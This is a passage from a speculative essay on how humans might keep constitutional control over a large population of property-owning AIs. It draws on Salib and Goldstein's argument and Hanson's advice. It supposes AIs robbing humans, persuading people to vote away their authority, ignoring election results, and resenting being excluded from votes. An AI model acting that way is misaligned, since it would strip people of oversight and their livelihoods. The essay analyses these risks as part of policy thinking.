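AIs' ethics could help too. If people owned 1% of all wealth, robbing them would make each AI only about 1% richer, so even a weak aversion to theft would be enough to stop it. That aversion would have to survive competition from less scrupulous AIs. AIs would also need scruples about more than theft, because an honest AI could still outbid a family for the land that grows the family's food.

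The most direct reply is to let only humans control the constitutional rules. AIs could own property and make contracts, but only people could decide who votes and how the law changes. Then the 100 trillion AIs could not vote to remove the oxygen. Salib and Goldstein give some reason to think AIs would accept this. Non-citizens and foreign companies already have fairly secure contract and property rights in the United States without full political rights, because taxing them too heavily would destroy the benefits of dealing with them.

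Formal authority would not be enough, however. People would need to understand the laws they were voting on, and officials would have to carry out the voters' decisions even when AIs ran most of the administration. If the state no longer depended on people for taxes, work or defence, it might keep holding elections but ignore the results. AIs could also persuade people to vote away their authority.

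Reserving votes for humans also conflicts with Hanson's advice to treat people and AIs as similarly as possible, because it draws a clear line between them at the highest level of the law. One compromise is to use the same courts, contracts and property law for everyone and restrict only constitutional votes. AIs would then depend on the same ordinary law as people, but they would also share a grievance, and whether they tolerated it might depend on how much they still gained from dealing with humans.
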